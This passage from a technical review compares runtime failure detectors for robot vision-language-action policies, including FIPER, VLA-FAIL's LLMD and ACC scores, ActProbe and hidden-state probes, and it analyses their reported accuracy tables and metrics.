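| OR, constant | 93% | 43% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| OR, time-varying | 100% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The 91% in the third row is 92% in the conference version of Römer and colleagues' paper. The main results use the version of FIPER in that row, so the headline numbers have no conformal guarantee. That version flagged 35% of successes when the targets were 1 to 10%. The conformal thresholds also missed their targets, which Römer and colleagues attribute to testing on altered scenes.

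Comparing the two rules under the same threshold exaggerates the advantage of AND, because OR needs a stricter threshold to be useful. A fairer comparison uses versions that catch about as many failures. AND with the time-varying threshold caught 91% and left 65% of successes unflagged, while OR with the constant threshold caught 93% and left 43% unflagged. AND still raised clearly fewer false alarms, but OR's average detection time was shorter, at 0.20 instead of 0.30. Römer and colleagues suggest OR for settings where a failure could hurt someone. They also tried a weighted sum of the two scores, which did no better and added a weight to tune for each task.

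The figures for successful rollouts cast doubt on their view that the 91% shows most failures involve both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. With the time-varying threshold, OR flagged 95% of successes and AND flagged 35%, so the two detectors' individual false-alarm rates must add up to at least 130%. ACE alone flagged 44% with nearly the same window. If the settings were otherwise the same, RND-OE flagged at least 86% of successes. An embedding score that exceeds its threshold in nearly every rollout will coincide with high entropy in most failures, whether or not novelty is related to those failures.

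This would also explain why RND-OE hardly changed ACE's results in simulation. One likely cause is that the threshold was set on the same rollouts the predictor was trained on. The predictor's error is usually smaller on those rollouts than on new ones, so the threshold will be too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate data, and suspect that using it would reduce false alarms.

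The constant threshold gives a better idea of how often the two signals occur together. With this threshold, 59% of failures set off both detectors at the same step, and 93% set off at least one. About a third of failures therefore set off only one detector, or both at different times.

### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

Römer and colleagues divided each score by its threshold and averaged the result within each of four groups of rollouts, defined by whether the rollout succeeded and whether the scene was altered. Failures in unaltered scenes can be compared with successes in altered ones only on the simulated tasks, because the real test sets contain no unaltered scenes.

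RND-OE and ACE both separated familiar failures from unfamiliar successes. RND-OE's margin was wider than those of PCA-kmeans and logpZO, mainly because high values were much more frequent in failed rollouts. ACE's margin was wider than those of STAC and RND-A. This is direct evidence that a novelty score doesn't have to flag every altered scene as a failure.

Average scores are a poor guide to which detector works best. The gap between failures and successes was generally smaller for the action-based scores, which Römer and colleagues interpret as a sign that failures are harder to detect from actions than from observations. Yet ACE on its own was more accurate than any of the embedding-based scores. PCA-kmeans had a large gap but still flagged 76% of successes. One brief spike is enough to cause a false alarm, even in a success with a low average. Outliers also distort ACE's averages, because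 its scores are divided by a threshold that is sometimes close to zero.

An operator would need the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar successes alone, but the test doesn't give it. FIPER flagged 43% of all successes on Sorting, 38% on Stacking and 56% on PushT. The Sorting and PushT rates exceed the 40% at which Podolinsky and colleagues consider a detector impractical. Römer and colleagues say that an overall accuracy of 78% may be too low for an assembly line, where missed failures and false alarms are both costly.

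The FIPER paper left VLAs to future work but expected the method to transfer, since it needs only embeddings and sampled actions. But Seligmann and colleagues found that drawing 32 chunks per step for ACE was too slow for live use on their VLAs, so they scored recorded rollouts instead. To run FIPER on OpenVLA, *ReAP* had to generate artificial alternatives to the policy's single action.

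## Alarming on either signal, mid-2026

VLA-FAIL (Seligmann and colleagues, June 2026) raises an alarm when either its embedding-based score or its action-based score is high, whereas FIPER does so only when both of its scores are high. VLA-FAIL works on VLAs fine-tuned for a particular task, and it needs the fine-tuning data but no recorded failures. Both scores need only one action chunk per step, so the detector adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

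### Distance in the last layer

The embedding-based score is the last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD). A VLA's final linear layer turns feature vectors into a chunk of actions, one vector per action. The tested policies produce 20 or 30 actions per chunk, and each vector has 1,024 numbers.

These policies generate actions by flow matching, starting from random noise, so their features depend on both the noise and the scene. LLMD removes the variation due to noise by reusing one noise vector and reading the features at the start of the flow. At later stages, the partly formed action depends on the scene, so no single fixed value would be normal in every scene.

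1. Run the policy over the fine-tuning data with the fixed noise, and compute a mean μₛ and a covariance Σₛ for each position s in the chunk.
2. At runtime, compute the feature vectors fₛ with the same noise.
3. Take the largest squared distance over all positions:

LLMD = maxₛ (fₛ − μₛ)ᵀ Σₛ⁻¹ (fₛ − μₛ).

### Disagreement relative to speed

Action chunk consistency (ACC) compares the unexecuted end of the last chunk with the start of the new one. For each of the three coordinates d of the hand's position, it takes the average absolute difference between the two plans and divides it by v_d, the range of positions that the new plan covers during the overlap:

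raw score = average over d of (mean |old plan − new plan| / v_d).

If the plans differ by 1 cm while the arm is about to travel 20 cm, the ratio is 0.05. If the arm is lining up a block and will move only 2 cm, the same difference gives a ratio of 0.5. A minimum value for v_d keeps the ratio from becoming very large when the arm is at rest.

The score is then heavily smoothed:

ACC = 0.9 × previous ACC + 0.1 × raw score.

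ACC is similar to the STAC-Single score in *SAFE*, with speed normalization and smoothing added. Because of the smoothing, a single change of plan adds only a tenth of its raw value to the score, and a constant mismatch takes seven planning steps to reach half its full value. ACC does not use the hand's rotation or the gripper command.

### A metric for early alarms

Seligmann and colleagues mainly report two metrics that need no fixed threshold. One is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR), which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged rollouts that fail, and recall is the share of failures that the detector flags. A perfect failure score has an AUCPR of 1, and guessing has an AUCPR equal to the failure rate, so values from tasks with different failure rates aren't directly comparable.

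Their new metric, AUCPDT, is the area under the penalized detection time curve. The penalized detection time at each threshold is the average time of the first alarm over all failures, as a fraction of the episode, with a missed failure counted as 1. For example, three failures with alarms at 0.2 and 0.5 and one miss would average 0.57. The curve plots this average against precision, from the failure rate up to 1. A lower area is better and indicates early alarms without many false ones.

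The worst possible AUCPDT equals the success rate, because the curve covers only that much of the precision axis. This makes scores on difficult tasks look better than they are. X-VLA, one of the two tested policies, succeeded in only 21% of its attempts to stack T-shaped blocks but 71% of its attempts at the drawer task, so a useless detector would score 0.21 on stacking and 0.71 on the drawer task.

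### Six real tasks and three action-based baselines

The tests use two policies, π0.5 with 3.6 billion parameters and X-VLA with 0.9 billion. The real-world tasks are stacking small blocks (Blocks), putting red cubes in a drawer (Drawer), nesting cups (Cups), moving a toy carrot and cookware (Kitchen), stacking T-shaped blocks (Stack T), and putting a cup of the requested color in a toy mixer (Mixer). Most combinations of task and policy have around 80 rollouts, with a range of 62 to 235. The rollouts include familiar layouts and altered ones in which the task is still possible.

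Every real rollout runs to the step limit, even after a success, so its length can't be used to tell whether it succeeded. Seligmann and colleagues trained the policies to return to a home position after finishing and stay there.

The baselines in the main comparison are ACE, STAC and the diffusion loss. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) uses the diffusion loss to decide when a robot should ask an expert to take over. Like the denoising loss in the Sentinel study, the diffusion loss is the policy's error in predicting noise added to its own action, averaged over many draws. *Diff-DAgger* calls the expert only when the loss stays above a threshold, set from the training data, for several consecutive steps, so brief fluctuations don't trigger a call.

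Seligmann and colleagues adapted this loss to flow matching and used 32 draws instead of the original 512. They also used 32 samples each for ACE and STAC, and ran all three baselines on recorded observations.

The main comparison includes no probe, logpZO or RND baseline, so it doesn't test LLMD against another embedding-based score. A separate test fitted RND and logpZO to the same last-layer features that LLMD uses. With X-VLA, average AUCPR was 0.92 for RND, 0.90 for logpZO and 0.91 for LLMD. With π0.5, it was 0.73, 0.76 and 0.72, respectively. The choice of distance therefore made little difference on average.

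### Which score wins depends on the task

The table gives AUCPR. The "Guessing" column is the failure rate, and the last column is the VLA-FAIL combination.

| Task and policy | Guessing | ACE | Diffusion loss | STAC | ACC | LLMD | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
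| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack T, X-VLA | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
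| Stack T, π0.5 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

ACC clearly outperforms LLMD on Blocks, but LLMD does better on Drawer. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of the two does well on nearly all tasks. The averages don't fully support that conclusion, since ACC alone averages 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the combination and 0.82 for LLMD. ACC never trailed LLMD by more than 0.07, while LLMD trailed ACC by 0.37 on Kitchen with π0.5.

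The combination averages 0.25 on AUCPDT, slightly better than the average of about 0.26 for each component. LLMD needs no smoothing, so it often gives earlier alarms, which partly offset its lower precision.

The combination does worse partly because of how Seligmann and colleagues turn an either-or rule into a single score. They convert both scores to ranks and use whichever rank points more strongly to failure, so a poor score has as much influence as a good one. This hurts performance on Kitchen with π0.5, where LLMD also varied widely across three choices of the fixed noise vector, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82. Fixing the noise vector keeps the score steady within a run, but the chosen vector may still be a poor one.

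The intervals are narrow in most other settings, but they reflect only the detectors' own randomness because all three repetitions use the same rollouts. On Drawer with X-VLA, the comparison uses about 25 failures, so gaps of a few hundredths aren't reliable.

### STAC in reverse

STAC scored 0.18 on Drawer with X-VLA, which is worse than guessing. The minimum possible score on that task is about 0.17, which would require rating every success as more likely to fail than every failure, so STAC's ranking was almost completely reversed. STAC also scored close to the minimum on four other X-VLA tasks, but it did very well on Cups. With π0.5, it beat guessing on all six tasks.

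Seligmann and colleagues suggest that STAC raises false alarms while a policy chooses between valid plans, because it compares sampled plans that the robot never executes. That doesn't easily explain why STAC worked with π0.5 on the same tasks.

Another possibility is that STAC reacts to a resting arm. Its similarity measure uses a width β, which Seligmann and colleagues set from the typical distance between samples. If they recompute β at each step, tiny differences between nearly identical plans could look like complete disagreement. This would mainly affect successful rollouts, since only a robot that has succeeded is supposed to rest. X-VLA's samples also seem unusually close together, since ACE needed cells 50 times smaller for it than for π0.5. ACC has a minimum speed to prevent this kind of problem. The study doesn't test this explanation, but STAC-Single was also worse than guessing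 on the real arm in *SAFE*, where rollouts likewise continued after success.

### What the design details contribute

LLMD performed much better with separate statistics for each position in the chunk. With one mean and covariance for all positions, its AUCPR fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on Kitchen with X-VLA and from 0.69 to 0.43 on Drawer with π0.5. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that predicting an action further ahead requires different features. RND performed better with fixed noise. When they fitted it to features computed with random noise at all flow steps, its average AUCPR on π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

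Speed normalization helped ACC most in simulation, raising AUCPR from 0.75 to 0.96 on the suite of long tasks with X-VLA. On real robots it usually added a few hundredths at most, and on Drawer with X-VLA it lowered AUCPR from 0.90 to 0.83. Without normalization, ACC would have matched LLMD on Drawer with X-VLA. ACC gets worse as the overlap between chunks shrinks, though it retains some signal with only one overlapping action.

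### A different ranking in simulation

LIBERO-Plus is a version of LIBERO that varies conditions such as lighting, camera position, object layout and instruction wording. Seligmann and colleagues ran each policy about 2,300 to 2,460 times on each of four suites. The table gives average AUCPR, then average AUCPDT.

| Score | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| ACC | 0.96 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.46 |
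| VLA-FAIL | 0.94 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.47 |
| LLMD | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| ACE | 0.82 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.43 |
| Diffusion loss | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.63 / 0.55 |

STAC has the highest AUCPR on all four suites with X-VLA and the lowest on all four with π0.5, roughly the opposite of its pattern on real robots. With X-VLA, it separated failures from successes almost perfectly but did so late, so it has the worst average AUCPDT.

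STAC's near-perfect result conflicts with another table in the same paper. STAC had an AUCPR of 1.00 with X-VLA on the suite of long tasks, but with a calibrated threshold it caught 36% of failures at a precision of 0.85. A precision-recall curve through that point can't have an area above about 0.94. The two results must come from different scores or different rollouts, which makes STAC's first place doubtful.

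LLMD's rank also depends on the metric. On the Object suite with X-VLA, its calibrated threshold caught every failure with a balanced accuracy of 0.99, the best of any detector, but its AUCPR was 0.90, behind ACC's 0.97. A few successful rollouts with extreme scores can lower AUCPR in this way, because it includes very high thresholds that an operator would never choose. With π0.5, the calibrated LLMD caught only 20 to 44% of failures.

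A later study, *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, also found that neither kind of score was consistently better. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) ran SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, in LIBERO while lighting, objects or the camera changed without warning. They compared failures and successes within each task and cut rollouts to equal length. Chunk consistency beat a Mahalanobis novelty score by roughly 0.09 AUROC on LIBERO-10. The two were almost equal on one set of spatial tasks, at 0.757 and 0.756, and novelty led by 0.025 on another.

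### Failures that only one score caught

Seligmann and colleagues found that ACC works well when an unfamiliar scene makes the robot move in rapid jerks. LLMD tends to catch more failures when the policy keeps retrying the same action or falls back on default movements that don't fit the scene. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

The share of failures that both methods catch can be calculated from the calibrated results. If ACC catches 35% of failures, LLMD catches 53%, and at least one of them catches 66%, then 22% are caught by both (35 + 53 − 66). The table applies this calculation to seven settings.

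| Task and policy | Both | Only ACC | Only LLMD | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 2% | 45% | 5% | 48% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 40% | 0% | 56% | 4% |
| Cups, X-VLA | 42% | 52% | 2% | 4% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 42% | 8% | 19% | 31% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 1% | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| Stack T, π0.5 | 22% | 13% | 31% | 34% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 8% | 9% | 16% | 67% |

Some of these differences come from the thresholds. Each threshold uses only 20 successes, and with a 5% target, the conformal rule picks the highest score among them. One success with an unusually high score can therefore keep a detector from raising alarms, which probably happened to LLMD on Kitchen with π0.5.

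On Mixer with π0.5, the combination missed two-thirds of failures, while ACE caught 77% with almost no false alarms. The actions did indicate failure there, mainly through the spread of the sampled plans rather than disagreement between successive plans.

### When to require both alarms

Römer and colleagues found that requiring both alarms works better than requiring only one, while VLA-FAIL requires only one. These choices are compatible, because the better rule depends on the kind of error the individual detectors make.

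Suppose two detectors each catch a share d of failures and flag a share f of successes, and their errors are independent. AND catches d² of failures and flags f² of successes. OR catches 1 − (1 − d)² of failures and flags 1 − (1 − f)² of successes. This gives the following balanced accuracies:

| Each detector | Alone | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, flags 10% of successes | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.885 |
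| Catches 98%, flags 50% of successes | 0.74 | 0.855 | 0.625 |

The difference between OR and AND is d(1 − d) − f(1 − f), where d is the share of failures each detector catches and f is the share of successes it flags. When d is above one half and f is below one half, OR is better if the share of failures missed is larger than f, because OR recovers missed failures and AND removes false alarms.

Averaged over the real tasks, ACC missed 33% of failures and flagged 7% of successes, while LLMD missed 49% and flagged 5%. These averages exclude Cups with π0.5, for which their paper repeats the X-VLA results. FIPER's two components, in their best individual settings, missed 8% and 11% of failures but flagged 44% and 55% of successes.

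Independence is a strong assumption, though. The next table keeps false alarms independent but varies how much the detectors overlap in the failures they catch. "Different failures" means they overlap as little as their detection rates allow.

| Each detector | Failures caught | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% caught, 10% flagged | The same | 0.895 | 0.805 |
| 80% caught, 10% flagged | Different | 0.795 | 0.905 |
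| 98% caught, 50% flagged | The same | 0.865 | 0.615 |
| 98% caught, 50% flagged | Different | 0.855 | 0.625 |

With the 80% detectors, the better rule depends on how much the failures they catch overlap. If they catch the same failures, OR adds false alarms without detecting any more failures. The 98% detectors miss so few failures that this overlap hardly matters, but the overlap between their false alarms does. If both flag the same half of the successes, AND scores 0.73, slightly worse than one detector alone. If they flag opposite halves, it scores 0.98.

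In every row, the balanced accuracies of AND and OR add up to twice that of one detector. More generally, their sum equals the sum for the two individual detectors, however much the alarms overlap, provided that the thresholds stay fixed and AND accepts alarms at different times in a rollout. On the same 11 settings, VLA-FAIL's scores average 0.80 for ACC, 0.73 for LLMD and 0.85 for the OR rule, so AND would have averaged about 0.68. Requiring both alarms at the same step, as FIPER does, would catch even fewer failures.

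Alarming on either signal (OR) didn't help on every task. On Stack T with π0.5, it raised the share of failures caught from LLMD's 53% to 66% without any false alarms. On Drawer with π0.5, it caught 69% of failures, compared with LLMD's 61%, but it also flagged 33% of successes, compared with LLMD's 12%, because the two detectors mostly raised false alarms on different rollouts. LLMD alone had the better balanced accuracy on Drawer, 0.74 compared with 0.68.

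## Probes trained on actions and probes trained on hidden states, 2026

In 2026, several groups tested whether actions or hidden states are the better input when both kinds of score are trained on the same labelled failures, and their results conflict. The comparisons in *SAFE*, FIPER and VLA-FAIL don't show which is better under that condition.

In *ActProbe* (June 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues made the strongest case for training probes on actions. Their probe takes only the policy's action chunks, the elapsed time and the written instruction as input. It needs no extra samples and no access to the policy's hidden states, as these papers usually call internal features.

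### What ActProbe computes

At each planning step, ActProbe reduces the policy's output to two numbers. The temporal consistency error (TCE) is the average squared difference between the old and new plans over the steps that both cover. The action chunk magnitude (ACM) is the length of the new chunk as a vector:

TCE = mean of (old plan − new plan)²

ACM = √(sum of the squares of all numbers in the new chunk)

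Suppose an arm moves along one axis. The old chunk ends with moves of 1 and 2, and the new chunk has moves of 1, 4 and 2. The chunks overlap for two steps, with squared differences of 0 and 4, so the TCE is 2. The ACM is √21, or about 4.6.

OpenVLA has no overlapping action chunks, so its TCE is the squared difference between successive actions, which measures jerkiness rather than a change of plan. Huang and colleagues include action magnitude because they expect oversized corrections before a failure, but a trained probe could also learn that a stuck arm outputs very small commands.

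A small recurrent network takes these two numbers and the fraction of the step limit that has elapsed. Its starting state is set by an embedding of the instruction from a separate language model. A final layer combines the network's memory with the current inputs, so the score can respond to slow drift or to a sudden jump. The whole probe has about 24,000 parameters. As in *SAFE*, every step of a failed rollout is labeled as a failure during training.

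### Early detection on unseen tasks

Huang and colleagues collected up to 50 rollouts per task in five settings. They ran π0 and OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, π0.5 and Nvidia's VLA GR00T on single-stage RoboCasa tasks, and π0.5 on five longer kitchen tasks. They held out three LIBERO tasks and seven RoboCasa tasks as unseen tasks, but none of the longer kitchen tasks.

The main metric is the AUROC of the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. Where that quarter ends depends on the rollout's full length, so the metric may still contain some length information. This is a question for the audits of autumn 2026. Each cell gives the result as a percentage, first for seen tasks and then for unseen tasks.

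| Setting | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Cosine k-NN | STAC-Single | LogpZO, on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 80.1 / 71.4 | 77.3 / 58.9 | 78.2 / 59.2 | 68.9 / 57.2 | 65.3 / 65.2 | 73.1 / 58.3 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 76.3 / 73.8 | 80.9 / 67.9 | 75.7 / 55.9 | 72.1 / 42.0 | none | 57.7 / 52.6 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 77.4 / 76.3 | 74.2 / 61.5 | 70.9 / 61.3 | 65.5 / 70.3 | 73.6 / 73.8 | 68.6 / 65.5 |
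| π0.5, RoboCasa | 70.0 / 73.8 | 73.7 / 71.0 | 74.9 / 73.1 | 56.3 / 44.4 | 62.3 / 66.0 | 70.7 / 67.2 |
| π0.5, long tasks | 82.7 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 71.1 | 77.7 | 73.8 |

Huang and colleagues fit the "LogpZO" in this table to action sequences, so it isn't the embedding-based score of the same name.

On unseen tasks, ActProbe has the highest AUROC in all four settings and leads SAFE-MLP by nine points on average. On seen tasks, it trails SAFE-MLP by 4.6 points on OpenVLA and by 3.7 on single-stage π0.5. Five of the seven other detectors beat it on single-stage π0.5, including two versions of the *SAFE* probes that use the loss from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues.

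Small gaps in this table are unreliable. An earlier set of ablations used the same two action features and reached 74.7 on π0's unseen tasks and 73.3 on GR00T's, each about three points from the table's result. ActProbe's lead of 2.8 points over SAFE-MLP on π0.5 could therefore be noise, but its leads of 12.5 points on π0 and 14.8 on GR00T are much larger.

### What remains without the clock and the instruction

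ActProbe uses the elapsed time and the instruction as well as actions. The instruction matters a lot. In a test on GR00T, Huang and colleagues trained a probe for each of five task categories and varied the text embedding.

| Category | SAFE-MLP | ActProbe, no text | ActProbe, correct text | ActProbe, text from another category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 68.5 | 61.2 | 72.5 | 59.2 |
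| Turn on or off | 72.5 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Open | 70.4 | 70.6 | 83.0 | 49.1 |
| Coffee | 77.4 | 62.8 | 82.3 | 40.0 |
| Close | 39.6 | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.9 |

With the correct text, ActProbe averages 76.8, compared with 65.7 for SAFE-MLP. Without text it averages 67.3, so most of the lead disappears, and the rest depends on the Close category, where SAFE-MLP does worse than guessing. The text embedding may help the probe judge how much movement is normal for a task. It may also help the probe predict which tasks usually fail, which would raise the AUROC even if the probe detected nothing in the robot's behavior.

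None of the ablations removes elapsed time, a serious omission because failed rollouts usually last longer. ActProbe's AUROC on unseen tasks for OpenVLA and GR00T was about 99 over whole rollouts and about 73 in the first quarter of a rollout.

Some of the result clearly comes from the actions. STAC-Single is untrained and uses neither the clock nor the instruction, but it averages 68.3 on the unseen tasks of the three policies with overlapping chunks. On the same tasks, SAFE-MLP averages 63.8 and ActProbe 73.8, so an untrained action score accounts for almost half of ActProbe's lead over SAFE-MLP. On π0.5, the average squared distance between resampled chunks scored 68.4 without any learning, compared with 72.1 for ActProbe in the same ablation. FIPER, which learns only from successes, scored 71.0.

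### Transfer to other tasks and robots

After training on all the pick-and-place tasks, ActProbe averaged an AUROC of 0.86 on five held-out RoboCasa tasks across GR00T and π0.5. Each AUROC covers a single task, so the probe couldn't do well just by recognizing the harder tasks. Transfer between policies was weaker, with a probe trained on GR00T scoring between 0.58 and 0.70 on π0.5, depending on the category.

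The real-robot test is much less encouraging than its presentation suggests. Huang and colleagues took a GR00T policy and detectors trained in simulation and tested them on a humanoid robot with two new pick tasks. A detector was counted as correct if it raised an alarm on a failure or raised no alarm on a success.

| Task | ActProbe | SAFE-MLP | STAC-Single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a pear | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
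| Pick up a milk carton | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 trials. The better of two trivial detectors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does, would have been correct in at least 12. The other two detectors tested did far worse than ActProbe. This may be because most trials failed and the thresholds from simulation were too high for the real robot.

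### Better training for hidden-state probes

ActProbe is compared mainly with SAFE-MLP, but a probe on hidden states can do better than SAFE-MLP. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent probe on the same kind of whole-rollout labels without treating every step of a failed rollout as a failure. The first term of their loss compares only the highest scores, pushing the highest score in a failed rollout above the highest in a successful one by a margin. A second term finds the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's score and pushes the average score after that rise above the average before it.

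On LIBERO-10, this training raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points over labelling every step, with the same hidden states and otherwise identical settings. On unseen tasks, the probe reached 0.83 on OpenVLA and 0.89 on π0, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for SAFE-MLP. The best scores based on repeated sampling, which included STAC, ACE and cluster entropy, reached 0.67 and 0.73. But those scores weren't trained on failures, so the comparison doesn't show whether hidden states or actions are the better input. Park and colleagues found sampling-based scores too slow for their real-robot tests and left them out.

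The November 2026 study of calibrated latent probing by Podolinsky and colleagues includes ActProbe, STAC and FailureSpot as action-based baselines, with STAC-Single among the STAC variants. FailureSpot is a mixed case because its detector takes hidden states as input but learns partly from targets computed from actions.

Podolinsky and colleagues trained their own recurrent probe only on hidden states from steps up to the labelled moment of failure. They reason that steps after the failure teach a probe what a failed attempt looks like, which doesn't help it predict one. They tested on LIBERO-10, with the main camera partly blocked in half the rollouts, and on 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a larger variant. They split LIBERO-X in three ways, holding out individual tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or whole skills such as stacking.

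The metric is the average share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores at most 20, because it flags failures and successes at the same rate and late alarms don't count. The table gives results on unseen tasks.

| Detector | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new tasks | LIBERO-X, new combinations | LIBERO-X, new skills |
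|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their probe | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Their probe, every step labelled | 52.0 | 43.8 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 39.9 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 |
| STAC | 36.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| FailureSpot | 36.2 | 44.7 | 20.4 | 26.2 | 19.6 |
| ActProbe | 26.7 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 |

ActProbe and the *SAFE* probes offer the fairest comparison of inputs here, since all of them learn from whole-rollout labels. SAFE-LSTM beats ActProbe in all five settings, by 8 to 27 points. ActProbe is near or below chance on LIBERO-X, even on seen tasks, where it scores between 12 and 20.

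Differences in tuning may explain part of the conflict with Huang and colleagues' results, since each study tuned the rival method less than it could have. Huang and colleagues ran the *SAFE* probes with default settings. Podolinsky and colleagues searched 12 configurations for each *SAFE* probe but trained ActProbe with only the single recipe in its code repository.

On the real robot, the study has no action-based baselines because the team hadn't saved the action chunks. The team's own probe scored 25.8 on unseen tasks and SAFE-LSTM scored 25.1, both only a little better than guessing.

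### Late alarms and wrong objects

Action-based scores may react to a mistake only once it disrupts the robot's movement. To test how much this timing matters, Podolinsky and colleagues counted as early any alarm raised up to two seconds after the labelled failure. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, STAC rose from 36.4 to 53.2, close to their own probe's 55.4, and ActProbe rose to 37.2. So on this policy, the action-based scores caught many failures soon after the mistake. On LIBERO-X, the extra two seconds added at most six points to either score, so lateness explains little of the gap there.

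LIBERO-X also has a different mix of failures from LIBERO-10. In 37% of LIBERO-X failures the robot acts on the wrong object, and in another 12% it takes the right object to the wrong place. On LIBERO-10, these two kinds together make up 11% of failures for GR00T and 14% for π0.5. The difference fits the view that probes trained on actions miss confident mistakes, but it is only indirect evidence. A direct test would compare how many wrong-object failures each detector catches.

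Hidden states might reveal such a mistake because they also contain information about the instruction, the objects and the state of the task. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) trained probes to estimate task progress from π0.5's hidden states. These probes worked better than similar probes on vision-language models that hadn't been trained on robot actions. As a failure score, estimated progress had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.94 on six real tasks that the probe hadn't been trained on.

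Podolinsky and colleagues also trained their probe to classify the failure mode, which none of their action-based baselines does. At the first alarm on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, it predicted the right mode 20 to 26% of the time, counting all modes equally, compared with 14% for guessing. The right mode was among its top three predictions 56 to 60% of the time, compared with about 43% for guessing. At the labelled moment of failure, the top prediction was right about 30% of the time, so the probe identifies the mode less accurately when the alarm comes early. On the real robot's unseen tasks, the top prediction was right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

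### Scene appearance in the hidden states

Huang and colleagues argue that hidden states mix the appearance of a scene with the policy's behavior, so a probe trained on them overfits to its training scenes. Their results fit this explanation. Across the four settings with unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP's average falls from 76.5 on seen tasks to 64.8 on unseen ones, while ActProbe's falls only from 76.0 to 73.8.

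In an ablation of ActProbe, adding the position and velocity of the robot's hand as inputs lowered the AUROC on unseen tasks from 73.0 to 62.6 on OpenVLA and from 73.3 to 68.9 on GR00T, but did not change it on π0. Results on seen tasks changed much less. Hand position depends on where a task's objects are, so it may improve a probe's predictions on familiar tasks but worsen them on new ones.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how strong a hidden-state probe can look in familiar conditions. Covering part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. A linear probe then separated the steps just before a failure from other steps in the same failed rollouts with an AUROC of 0.972, while the variance of the policy's actions under small changes to the image scored 0.496.

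The gap between the probe and the action score exaggerates the advantage of hidden states. The action score was not trained, while the probe's training and test rollouts shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same probe scored 0.689. It also gave more than three separate warnings per rollout under ordinary conditions.

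Overfitting to scenes is therefore a problem, but it doesn't make hidden states worse than actions in general. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe also loses a lot of accuracy on unseen tasks but still beats ActProbe there. On new skills, their probe's score fell from 39.0 to 21.6 when they labelled every step of a failed rollout as a failure, so part of the apparent weakness of hidden states comes from how developers train the probes.

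### Monitoring named features

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the contents of hidden states with a sparse autoencoder before using them to detect failures. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden-state vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They named a feature after a concept, such as "gripper closing next", if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active. A monitor trained on labelled failures then tracked how long each named feature had been active and how often it switched on and off.

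If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, the monitor can report that the policy chose to close the gripper too early. This error would be hard to distinguish from a misjudgment of the bowl's position using the actions alone.

The only detection baseline is the same kind of monitor on the full hidden states, so the study can't show whether hidden states are better than actions. The table gives AUROC with 95% intervals, and all three rows use π0.5.

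| Test | Failures, successes | Full hidden states | Named features |
|---|---|---|---|
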